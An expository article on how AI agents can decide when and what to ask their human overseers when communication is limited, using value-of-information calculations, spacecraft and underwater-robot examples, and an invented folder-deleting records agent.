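# Oversight of AI agents when the channel to human overseers is narrow

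## What makes the channel between an AI agent and its overseer narrow?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to messages, an agent opens files, runs commands, operates other software and changes things as it works. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

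The overseer is the human who instructs, answers, corrects or stops the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, describes oversight that starts when developers configure the agent and plan the task, and continues as they check its output. At each stage, the agent has usually seen more than it can pass on, and it may need more guidance than the overseer has time to give.

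"Channel" here means everything a message must pass through between agent and overseer, including the radio link or chat window, the queue of unread messages, and the overseer's attention. Attention is included because a report that nobody reads has not reached the overseer.

In spaceflight terms, downlink is traffic from the agent to the overseer, such as reports and questions, and uplink is traffic from the overseer to the agent, such as instructions and answers. The two can take different routes. According to NASA JPL's *Telecommunications*, the Perseverance rover on Mars routinely receives its commands directly from Earth each Martian morning, but sends 99.9% of its science data through a different antenna to spacecraft passing overhead. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes uplink teams who must convey what they intend, and downlink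 teams who must work out what the spacecraft decided, why, and what condition it is now in. The downlink job gets harder as the spacecraft makes more of its own decisions, because it may have reacted to something that nobody on the ground has seen yet.

The channel to the Mars rover Perseverance is narrow because engineers send its daily instructions in a reserved slot on a giant antenna, timed for when the rover wakes and points its own antenna at Earth (NASA, *Speaking Percy's Language*). An underwater robot is limited by bandwidth, so it cannot stream video to the surface. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the robot sends up a compressed map of the terrain, and a scientist tells it which kinds of terrain deserve a closer look.

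The third case happens in an ordinary office. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two Codex agents that have stopped at the same time. One is building a daily sales report and needs to be told which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to be told whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both are waiting for the same person to answer, so even an excellent internet connection makes no difference.

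### Four limits

A channel can be narrow because each message carries few bits, messages take a long time to arrive, the link is open only some of the time, or the human overseer can take in only so much. Fixing one of these limits often does nothing for another, so it is a mistake to group them all as "limited bandwidth", as people tend to do.

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. If every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, twenty answers single out one item among 2^20, or about a million. An answer gives less information when it is easier to predict. If the asker is already 95% sure of it, hearing it gives about 0.29 bits on average.

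Underwater robots can send little data because they have to use sound. Radio waves fade within a few metres of water and light within about a hundred. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025), in *Underwater acoustic communications*, put the data rate at a few kilobits (thousands of bits) per second over 10 km. One remedy is to send less and choose it better. Girdhar and colleagues' robot labels each small patch of ground by the type of scene it contains, then compresses the resulting picture before sending it. Such a summary always loses some information, and rate-distortion theory describes the best possible trade-off between length and loss. Engineers can also widen the link with relays. Li and colleagues calculate that a single 100 km hop leaves a usable band of about 1 kHz, while splitting the distance into ten 10 km hops raises this to about 10 kHz.

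Those relays do not make sound travel any faster, so at roughly 1,500 metres per second it still needs more than a minute to cover the 100 km. Delay limits the channel separately from data rate, as space communication shows even more clearly. In December 2023 a laser aboard the Psyche spacecraft sent a video to Earth at 267 megabits per second, about as fast as home broadband, using a system that NASA designed to beat the best deep-space radio by a factor of 10 to 100. The signal still took about 101 seconds to arrive, according to NASA JPL's *Explaining the First Ultra HD Video Sent From Deep Space via Laser*. For Mars, NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives a one-way travel time of between 3 and 22.4 minutes, so an agent there can wait about 45 minutes for an answer even if the person replies instantly. A better transmitter cannot shorten this delay, so the agent has to ask before it gets stuck,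 find other work in the meantime, or carry instructions that cover the likely surprises, which is roughly how rover teams plan.

A fast link can also be unavailable for much of the day. Mars turns, so a rover has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. NASA also expects planned outages at solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between the two planets, and unplanned ones from bad weather in space or on Earth. *Mars Relay Network* reports that three orbiters relayed a total of about 3,190 megabits a day from February to May 2026. The rovers' radios can reach 2 megabits per second, fast enough to carry a day's traffic in under half an hour, but for most of the day no orbiter is overhead to receive it.

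More contact windows help when contact is intermittent, as does better use of the existing ones. When the Mars orbiter MAVEN fell silent in December 2025, other orbiters relayed more data and the daily total held up. An agent that cannot add contact windows can at least have its questions ready when one opens, and save some work for the wait that does not depend on the answers.

The human overseer also limits the channel. Zheng and Meister estimate that people process information at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. A fast typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Their estimates for competitive card memorisers and video-game players are within a factor of two of that rate. Their table puts reading higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the figure of 10 is best treated as an order of magnitude.

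*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to this figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement. They may well be right, but an overseer's work consists of deliberate thought, so the limit still applies to it. Even a link that engineers regard as very poor can deliver information faster than an overseer can read it. Ten minutes of reading at the top rate takes in 27,000 bits, which Girdhar and colleagues' underwater modem could deliver in about three seconds at its peak of about 10 kilobits per second.

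A faster connection therefore does not help a busy reader. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this would remain true if the connection ran directly into the brain. More electrodes can sharpen the signal and bypass a damaged pathway, but the person still has to form a meaning, select it and confirm it. Jiang does not test this experimentally, and leaves open how fast thought might run if the body did not limit it.

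Software teams have already run into a limit on how many agents one person can supervise. In *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, a post on OpenAI's engineering blog, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that most of their engineers could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at a time. Beyond that, productivity dropped and people forgot which session was doing what. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, so some people already work close to this limit.

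The OpenAI team's remedy was to stop steering sessions one by one. Agents picked up tasks from a shared list, and humans reviewed the results. One engineer then made three major changes from a phone in a cabin with terrible wifi. The work went fine despite the much worse connection because the connection had never been the problem. However, engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through a task, and some results completely failed to achieve the task's goal.

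When several agents share one overseer, their questions also form a queue, and the overseer gets tired from answering them. Agents can ease both problems by asking fewer questions and finding out more for themselves.

### What the agent can do

At each moment the agent has a few choices. The agent with the sales report, for example, can act by picking a time zone and building the report. It can ask which time zone to use, or wait. It can report its assumption by delivering the figures with a note on the time zone it used. Or it can fall back on a default action if no answer arrives, such as using the head office's time zone.

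Someone should deliberately choose what an agent does by default when nobody replies, because an agent without instructions for that case will still do something, even if it only waits.

An agent can combine these choices. In Wang and colleagues' model, it can send a question and carry on with parts of the job that do not depend on the answer. It can also keep searching the records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the human gets to it. The model applies separate penalties for each period of delay, for notifying the person and for the time the person spends answering. A withdrawn question therefore still incurs the penalty for notifying the person, but not the one for answering time. The model leaves out one choice that matters a great deal in practice, which is to go ahead on a guess and risk having to redo the work.

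### Belief and expected value

To choose sensibly, the agent needs to keep track of what it does not know. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the unknown facts. It should update these probabilities as evidence comes in, and a search that finds nothing is also evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on purchasing tasks in which the agent lacked one requirement, the longest delivery time the buyer would accept. The records had a 30% chance of containing it, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it was there. Out of 100 such tasks, the requirement would be on file in 30, and one search would find it in 24. The search would fail in the other 76, and the requirement would be on file in only 6 of those. One failed search therefore lowers the agent's belief that the requirement is on file from 30% to about 8%. A second search would succeed only about 6% of the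 time, so asking the human looks much better than it did before the first search.

Expected value is a way to use beliefs about possible outcomes to make a decision. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This is the average result the action would bring over many such cases, which can differ a lot from its most likely result in a single case.

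### The records agent

A small invented example makes this concrete. A records agent has the job of clearing duplicate folders from an organisation's files. Most of the folders really are unneeded copies, but a few contain something that somebody still relies on, and the agent cannot always tell which. It reaches its overseer once a day. The stakes, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Folder is unneeded | Folder is needed |
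|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −200 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to a particular folder being needed. Deleting the folder has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*, and keeping it has an expected value of zero. Deleting is therefore better only when *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

That is a strict standard. If the agent is 90% sure that a folder is unneeded, deleting it still has an expected value of −11, so the agent should keep it. At 98% sure, the expected value is +5.8, and the agent can delete the folder without asking anyone. Keeping a folder is a natural default because it can never lose anything, but an agent that kept every folder would be useless.

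The overseer could settle the doubtful cases, but the agent can reach the overseer only once a day. A question that comes up just after the daily exchange goes unread for almost a full day. Bandwidth is hardly a concern, because each question is short and the answer is a yes or a no. If the agent saves up three hundred doubtful folders for the next exchange, the link can easily carry the list, and the limit becomes the overseer's attention.

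The agent then has to pick which folders to ask about, and counting bits is a poor guide. If the agent thinks a folder has a 50% chance of being needed, the answer carries one bit, compared with an average of only 0.29 of a bit at a 5% chance. Yet the 5% folder is the better one to ask about, because the answer will nearly always let the agent delete something it would otherwise have kept. The agent has to compare the value of information, meaning how much an answer is expected to improve its decision, before subtracting the burden of asking.

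## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking when the value of information outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

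To calculate the value of information, the agent works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. It then imagines each possible answer, works out the best action it could take after hearing that answer, and averages the results according to how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the value of the best action now. In symbols:

V(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) · *U*(θ, *a*)

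VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) · V(*b* | *y*) − V(*b*)

Here θ is one way the facts might be, *b*(θ) is the probability the agent gives it, and *U*(θ, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* if θ is true. Each *y* is a possible answer to question *q*, and *b* | *y* is the agent's belief after hearing *y*.

### Pricing a question about a folder

Suppose the records agent thinks a folder has a 10% chance of being needed. Without an answer, it keeps the folder and gets 0. If the overseer always answers correctly, the agent has a 90% chance of learning that the folder is not needed and gaining 10 by deleting it. Otherwise, it keeps the folder and gets 0. The answer is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Decision theorists call this the value of perfect information.

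At a 50% chance, an answer is worth only 5. The agent would keep the folder anyway, so an answer helps only by permitting a deletion, which is now less likely. At a 1% chance, the agent would delete the folder anyway, so an answer helps only by preventing a harmful deletion. This happens one time in a hundred and saves 200, so the answer is worth 2 on average. The value peaks at about 9.5 at the 4.8% threshold, where the agent is indifferent between deleting and keeping the folder.

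| Chance the folder is needed | Bits in a reliable answer | Best action without asking | Value of a reliable answer | Value if the overseer is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | Delete | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4.8% | 0.28 | Either | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | Keep | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Keep | 5.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | Keep | 1.0 | 0 |

An answer about a 10% folder contains the same number of bits as an answer about a 90% folder but is worth nine times as much.

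The last column deals with imperfect information. Suppose the folder has a 10% chance of being needed, and the overseer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not it is needed. The overseer then calls the folder unneeded correctly in 81% of cases and mistakenly in 1%. If the agent deletes the folder whenever the overseer calls it unneeded, the expected value is 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 6.1.

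For the 50% folder, the same overseer's answer is worth nothing. If the overseer says the folder is unneeded, there is still a 10% chance that it is needed, which is too high for the agent to delete it. The agent will therefore keep the folder whatever the overseer says, even though the answer carries about half a bit of information.

A free answer never lowers the expected value for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best action each time, because the agent can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a short proof. But an agent that misjudges its overseer can do worse by asking. If it treated the overseer above as infallible, it would delete the 50% folder whenever the overseer said the folder was unneeded. That policy has an expected value of −5.5, compared with 0 for keeping the folder without asking.

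Philosophers call the result about free information Good's theorem. *The Value of Knowledge* states two of its assumptions, that asking does not itself change the relevant facts and that the agent has equivalent actions available afterwards. A question that waits overnight can violate both, since somebody may move the folder before the answer arrives.

An overseer's answer can change what an agent has authority to do as well as what it believes, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts both as possible benefits of asking. An agent that is nearly certain its overseer would agree may still need to ask, because it has no right to go ahead without permission.

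### Uncertainty, information and reward

Designers have used three main rules for picking a question. An agent can ask about whatever it is most uncertain of. It can ask the question with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce its overall uncertainty. Or it can ask the question with the greatest value of information, meaning the one whose answer should most improve the result of its actions.

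Asking about the most uncertain fact may not produce the most information gain, because that fact may have little bearing on others. If one photograph of the seabed is unlike all the rest, a robot may have no idea whether a scientist would find it interesting, but it would learn little about the other photographs from the answer.

Information gain is still a popular criterion for choosing questions. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that writes several clarifying questions, simulates a user's answer to each, and has several language models answer the original request again with that extra information. The method then groups their responses by meaning and picks the question after which the models disagree least. It does not account for how serious the consequences of a wrong response would be.

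*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that ranking questions by information gain can be arbitrarily worse than ranking them by their value to the decision. The proof uses two unknown facts. Suppose the first is a coin flip, and a mistake about it loses 1 point. The agent is 90% sure of the second, and a mistake about it loses 100 points. Asking about the first yields 1 bit and saves 0.5 points on average. Asking about the second yields 0.47 bits and saves 10 points on average. An agent that ranks by information gain asks about the coin flip and gets a twentieth of the available value. Reducing the loss from a mistake about the coin flip can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

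*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that send messages to each other. A query that reveals a lot about the receiving model is still worthless if the sender would have written the same message without it.

Information gain is still a suitable measure for an agent whose job is to find something out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent is rewarded only for giving a high probability to the truth. It is also a good way to weed out useless questions, since an answer that teaches the agent nothing cannot improve its decision. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) tested language models on a version of the game Battleship in which a player can ask about the hidden ships before firing. Of the questions asked by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 14.6% had no information gain.

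### Early tests on simulated robots

Researchers were comparing these rules well before language models could ask questions. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) gave a simulated agent a method for deciding whether to ask its human operator about its surroundings. "Myopic" means that the agent evaluates each question without considering any it might ask later.

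Cohn and colleagues define the gain from an answer as the value of the agent's new plan minus the value of its old one, judging both by what the agent knows after the answer. Defined this way, the gain can never be negative. Suppose the records agent is about to delete a folder that has a 1% chance of being needed, and deleting it has an expected value of 7.9. If the overseer says the folder is needed, the agent keeps it and gets 0. Deleting it would have lost 200, so the answer gained 200. Comparing the 0 with the earlier estimate of 7.9 would wrongly show a loss of 7.9.

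In a test of the method on a nine-square grid, the agent could ask how its moves would turn out in one square. A random question improved its result by 0.382 on average, and the question chosen by the method improved it by 0.715. The best single question, picked with hindsight and used in every trial, improved it by 0.740. The improvement rose to 0.869 when the agent waited to ask until the answer could affect its next move. Waiting made sense because the operator answered at once. An agent that has to wait a day for a reply would need to ask much earlier.

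Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), compared two rules for choosing which question an agent should ask its operator. The agent knew how its world worked but not what its operator wanted, and could ask what the operator would do in a given situation. Under one rule, the agent asked about the situation where it was most uncertain what the operator would do. Under the other, it asked the question it expected to increase long-term reward the most.

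The first test took place on a grid of 441 squares, with rewarding or harmful regions in unknown places. When rewards soon after the start mattered most, the gain rule did much better. The uncertainty rule did about as badly as asking at random because it spread its questions evenly over the grid, including parts the agent would take a long time to reach. When the distant future mattered most, the gain rule did better again because it asked about the region where the agent would eventually settle. At one setting in between, however, the uncertainty rule was ahead at the fourth and fifth questions, which shows that picking the best next question each time does not always produce the best set.

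The uncertainty rule was also about 200 times faster to compute. In a simulated driving task with limited time to think, it found better questions than the gain rule when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose. A hybrid rule used uncertainty to rank 16 candidate questions, then spent its remaining time calculating the expected gain of the most promising ones. It did at least as well as either of the other rules at every time limit tested. This approach seems sensible for any agent that has more possible questions than it can evaluate properly.

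The operator in these experiments was a computer program, and the agent could reach it at any time. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) addresses a narrow channel directly. The robot explores places like the seabed and takes far more photographs than it can send. It picks one to send to a scientist, who says whether it is interesting, and the robot uses the reply to plan a route past more things of interest.

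The selection rule uses regret, which is how much worse a choice is than the best choice in hindsight. For each unsent photograph, the robot plans its route again twice, once as if the scientist had called the photograph interesting and once as if the scientist had called it not interesting. In each case it calculates how much better the new route would be than the current one. It then averages the two figures, weighted by its estimate of how likely each reply is. If neither reply would change the route, the photograph scores zero and is not worth sending.

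Jamieson and colleagues compared this rule with choosing photographs at random, at regular intervals or by information gain. They ran 69,120 simulations at different bandwidths, on artificial maps and on a map of a real coral reef. The regret rule matched or beat the others at every bandwidth, and at some limited bandwidths it collected up to 17% more reward than the next-best rule. The advantage was smaller when the robot could send nearly every photograph, or so few that it hardly learned anything before the mission ended.

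The robot that used information gain collected less but ended up with a more accurate picture of what the scientist found interesting. Jamieson and colleagues recommend information gain for training a robot before it sets out, and regret for choosing questions during the mission. Once the robot is on the seabed, accurate knowledge of places it will never visit is of little use.

### Value of information in language-model agents

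These older agents needed a mathematical model of their world, which hardly anyone has for office work. A language model can fill in the missing parts by estimating probabilities, inventing questions and guessing how a person would reply. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an algorithm of this kind. On each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the possible things the user might want and gives each a probability.
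2. It works out the expected value of its best action given those probabilities.
3. It writes a handful of candidate questions, with a short list of possible answers to each.
4. For each question, it predicts what the user would reply if each possibility were true. Combining these predictions with its probabilities shows how likely each reply is.
5. For each reply, it adds the imagined exchange to the conversation, estimates the probabilities afresh, and finds its new best action.
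6. It averages the values of those best actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
7. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it, hears the real reply and starts again. If not, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases, choose one of three flights to suit someone's tastes, and shop for a product after the researchers removed details from the request. They compared this agent with others that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked whenever they thought they needed to, or kept asking until their confidence passed a set threshold.

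The value-of-information agent differed most clearly from an agent with a confidence threshold when the stakes varied. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a correct animal scored 1, a correct diagnosis scored 10, and each question deducted 0.05. A question was therefore worth asking only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points for an animal, or half a percentage point for a diagnosis. In one animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while an agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17. In one medical case, the threshold agent would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and chose the right one.

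On flights, GPT-4.1 with the new method asked about 1.5 questions on average and chose as well as it did with four fixed questions. On shopping, it roughly tied with the best confidence threshold. A tie is still useful because the best threshold changed with the task and the penalty for asking, and someone had to find it by trial and error.

The results for animals and diagnoses together are less one-sided. Their combined score corresponds to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect player who asked nothing would get 20. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the new method and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold, but it scored 14.40 by asking as many questions as the rules allowed. When the penalty is this small, being selective about questions gains little. With a penalty of 0.05, asking as many questions as allowed scored only 6.00, while the new method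 scored 9.07.

Dong and colleagues report their largest advantage, 1.36 points, for Gemini with a penalty of 0.05 per question. A fuller set of results in the same paper gives different scores for that setting, which reduce the advantage to 0.26. With a penalty of 0.10, Gemini did worse than a well-chosen confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, when it could have scored 0 by never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities would not, on average, lose more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers, so Gemini must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

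Nguyen-Hien and colleagues test decision value against information gain more directly. They built two versions of an assistant for ambiguous questions that differed only in which of the two they aimed for. With a small Llama model, the decision-value version reached its best score of 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The same model scored only 0.62 when it had access to the right answer, so the scores lie in a narrow range, and the reduction in questions is more impressive than the gain in quality.

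The assistant also benefited from considering what would happen if it did not ask. In one variant, the simulated user could correct a bad answer afterwards. The decision-value version then needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total, compared with 6.9 for information gain, and scored almost the same. The records agent could also benefit from a recycle bin. If restoring a needed folder cost 20 instead of 200, the agent could delete a folder with a 10% chance of being needed without asking, and an answer about it would be worth 2 instead of 9. Engineers' time is often better spent making actions easier to undo than improving the agent's questions.

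### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations need probabilities, utilities (the values of the possible outcomes) and a number for how much the user's effort counts against asking. The arithmetic is easy, but an agent that starts with bad numbers will confidently ask the wrong questions.

Overconfidence is especially harmful because it removes the agent's reason to ask. Suppose the records agent estimates a 2% chance that a folder will be needed, when folders like it are needed 10% of the time, and that asking reduces the payoff by 5. The agent calculates that an answer is worth only 4, so it deletes the folder without asking. The true expected value of doing so is −11, whereas asking first would have had an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4.

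Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonable for animals but less reliable for diseases, where mistakes mattered more. The agent must also predict how an answer will change its beliefs. A key difficulty, according to *BED-LLM* (2025), is that a language model's uncertainty after an answer may differ from what it expected. Training a model to predict a question's value directly does not remove the problem. *LAVOIR* (2026) reports that, on unfamiliar data, such a predictor failed to learn that questions lose value as the agent becomes certain.

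An agent that looks only one question ahead makes a further error, even when its probabilities are right. For the 50% folder, one answer from an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth nothing. But if two people with that error rate independently say that the folder is unneeded, the chance that it is needed falls to about 1.2%, and the agent can delete it. Asking both people is worth 3.05, but an agent that values each question separately will never ask the first one.

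Utilities are harder to check than probabilities, because no record of past cases shows what they should have been. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that the value of information can depend strongly on the decision-maker's preferences, and that the calculation does not directly cover cases where nobody has specified what decision the information is for. Dong and colleagues declared in their experiments that a diagnosis was worth ten animals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model score how well a response would suit each possible user. An agent cannot learn from either approach how bad it would be to lose a particular folder, and the overseer may never have thought about it.

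Some mistakes about utilities matter less than others. If the loss from deleting a needed folder were actually 2,000 instead of 200, a perfect answer about the 10% folder would still be worth 9, because the agent would keep the folder without an answer at either figure. But the value of an answer from an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time would fall from 6.1 to zero, because even a small chance of deleting a needed folder would now outweigh the benefit of deleting an unneeded one. Higher stakes can thus make a fallible overseer's answer less useful, in which case the agent needs better evidence or a safer action.

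The penalty for asking is the crudest of the three inputs. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that human effort is more complicated than that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit incur no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it reaches 1, the maximum reward for a response. This penalises long-winded questions, but an agent can still ask ten short ones without penalty, even if the user finds them annoying.

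A fixed penalty per question is a poor way to model a narrow channel. If the records agent's overseer will answer only ten questions a day, the agent can't ask an eleventh, however large a penalty it would accept. When it asks about one folder, it gives up the value of an answer about another folder that it has to leave out.

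## How should a limited number of questions be spread over a long task?

An agent with a limited number of questions should ask one only if the answer is worth more than any other use of that question. Suppose the records agent has five doubtful folders and may ask about two of them. Their chances of being needed are 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, so reliable answers are worth 2, 9.5, 9, 7 and 5 respectively. The agent should ask about the 5% and 10% folders, for a total of 18.5, compared with an average of 13 if it picked two at random.

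The best question the agent has to leave out is worth 7, so allowing a third question would add 7. Economists call this added value the shadow price of the budget. The agent will choose the right two questions if it asks only those worth more than a threshold set anywhere between 7 and 9.

A threshold works like a penalty for each question, which *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) distinguishes from a budget. But the right threshold depends on what else there is to ask. With a fixed threshold of 8, the agent would try to ask fifty questions on a day with fifty 10% folders. On a day when every folder was at 50%, it would ask nothing and leave both questions unused.

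### Folders that arrive one by one

Partway through a long task, an agent does not know what it will want to ask later. Suppose the five folders arrive one at a time, each is equally likely to be any of the five kinds, and the agent must settle each folder before it opens the next.

The agent can find its thresholds by working backwards. At the last folder, a saved question is worthless, so the agent should use one if it has one. At the fourth folder, a saved question is worth 6.5, the average value of an answer about the fifth. If the agent has only one question left, it should therefore ask only if the answer is worth more than 6.5. At the third folder, a single saved question is worth 7.7, because there is a 60% chance that the fourth folder will clear the 6.5 threshold, with an answer worth 8.5 on average. Continuing in this way gives the full set of thresholds:

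| Folders still to come | Threshold with one question left | Threshold with two questions left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should be choosier when it has few questions left and less choosy as the task nears its end. If the folders arrive in the order 50%, 30%, 5%, 1%, 10%, it skips the first and asks about the second and third, for a total of 16.5. The best pair would have totaled 18.5. Averaged over all possible arrivals, the thresholds yield 16.8, compared with 13 for asking about the first two folders and 17.4 for an agent that sees all five before choosing. The thresholds therefore avoid most of the loss from not knowing which folders will come later.

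Thresholds of this kind are the best policy for a wide range of problems in which someone must accept or reject items as they arrive, according to *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019). The paper builds on a 1972 result by Derman, Lieberman and Ross. To calculate the thresholds for folders, though, the agent needs to know how valuable later questions tend to be and how long the task will last.

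The secretary problem shows how much harder the choice is without that knowledge. Someone sees candidates in random order, can only rank each against those already seen, and wants to pick the best. For a long sequence, the best policy is to let about the first 37% go by and then take the next candidate who beats all of them. This policy succeeds about 37% of the time. If the length is also unknown, and every length up to some maximum is equally likely, the best success rate falls to about 27%.

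### What a cap costs in practice

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) capped the number of questions that eight language models could ask at one, two or three per task. The models were doing customer-service work for simulated users, and without a cap they asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. To measure the burden on the user's attention, the researchers counted each question as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking.

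A cap of one question cut this burden by 73%, and a cap of three cut it by 36%. The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they could earn much of this reward without asking anything. Of the reward that questions added, a cap of one kept 49% and a cap of three kept 80%.

On a 100-point scale, the questions that a cap of three ruled out would have earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. This figure is a measured value of the shadow price. The cap benefits only users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention.

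The best cap also depended on how well a model asked questions. When each unit of attention carried a three-point penalty, the three most efficient askers did best with two or three questions and the other five did best with one. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. A filter based on estimated information gain did not reduce it at all, which is less surprising given that information gain is a poor guide to the value of a decision.

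### Questions that matter only together

A threshold does not help with questions that are worth asking only together, such as asking two fallible people about the 50% folder. Questions about two different facts can also have this problem. Suppose an action gains 10 if two facts both hold and loses 10 otherwise, and each fact independently has a 50% chance of holding. Without asking, the action has an expected value of −5, so the agent does nothing and gets 0. Learning that one fact holds raises the action's expected value only to 0, so asking about either fact alone is worth nothing. But an agent that asks about both has a 25% chance of finding that both hold and gaining 10, so the two questions together are worth 2.5.

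An agent that plans ahead can ask about the first fact and stop if that fact is false. The agent then needs only 1.5 questions on average to get the full 2.5.

The same thing can happen with information gain. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an example in which two observations each reveal nothing about an unknown fact but together settle it. For instance, learning how one of two coins landed does not help determine whether they match.

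Picking the best question each time works well when questions have diminishing returns, so that each one adds less the more the agent has already asked. This property is called submodularity. Information gain has it under certain independence conditions, for example when each answer is a separate clue to the same underlying fact. The value of information for a decision does not always have it, because it may take several answers together to change what the agent does.

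Krause and Guestrin show that finding the best set of questions is extremely hard in general, even for some models in which ordinary probability calculations are easy. However, they give efficient exact methods for facts that form a chain, such as a series of temperature readings in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. An agent with a hundred candidate questions can check all 4,950 pairs, but there are 161,700 sets of three, so it soon has to rely on judgement about which facts belong together.

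### Rules and single cases

An agent can settle many cases with one question by asking for a rule. Suppose 40 folders are exports from an old payroll system, and each has a 10% chance of being needed. Asking about two of them is worth 18. The agent could instead ask whether it may delete exports from that system. Suppose the overseer has a 90% chance of saying yes, and that 2% of the exports would still be needed in that case. Deleting an export would then have an expected value of 10 − 210 × 0.02 = 5.8, so the question is worth 0.9 × 40 × 5.8, or about 209.

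Even a small share of exceptions can make a rule useless. If 5% of the exports were exceptions, the rule would have no value, because deletion is worthwhile only when the share is below 4.8%. A good second question might therefore be what the exceptions have in common.

Rules are also worth more early on. If the agent waits until only ten exports remain, the same question is worth about 52. This conflicts with the advice to save questions for later, which is based on the assumption that each answer helps with only one folder.

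An agent that forgets a rule may waste another question on it. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a word-for-word record of the user's answers and had the model check each proposed question against it. Under the same caps, this reduced the burden by another 13% with little loss of reward. Checking questions without the record gave worse results for the same burden. Even with the record, the model sometimes blocked a question the agent should have asked, because it mistook options on a product page for the shopper's stated preferences. An agent can also apply a remembered rule to cases it doesn't cover.

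### Choosing questions by worst-case regret

The agent may have no trustworthy probabilities for what its overseer wants. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, replace them with a range for each unknown reward. For each possible policy, the agent finds the rewards within those ranges that would make it regret that policy most. It then picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is called minimax regret:

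R(*f*, *r*) = max over *g* of [value of *g* under *r*] − [value of *f* under *r*]

MMR = min over *f* of max over *r* of R(*f*, *r*)

Here *f* and *g* are policies and *r* is one possible set of rewards.

Suppose a folder has a 10% chance of being needed, and the agent knows only that deleting a needed folder would lose between 20 and 200. Deleting this folder then has an expected value between −11 and +7. The worst-case regret is 11 for deleting it and 7 for keeping it, so the agent keeps it.

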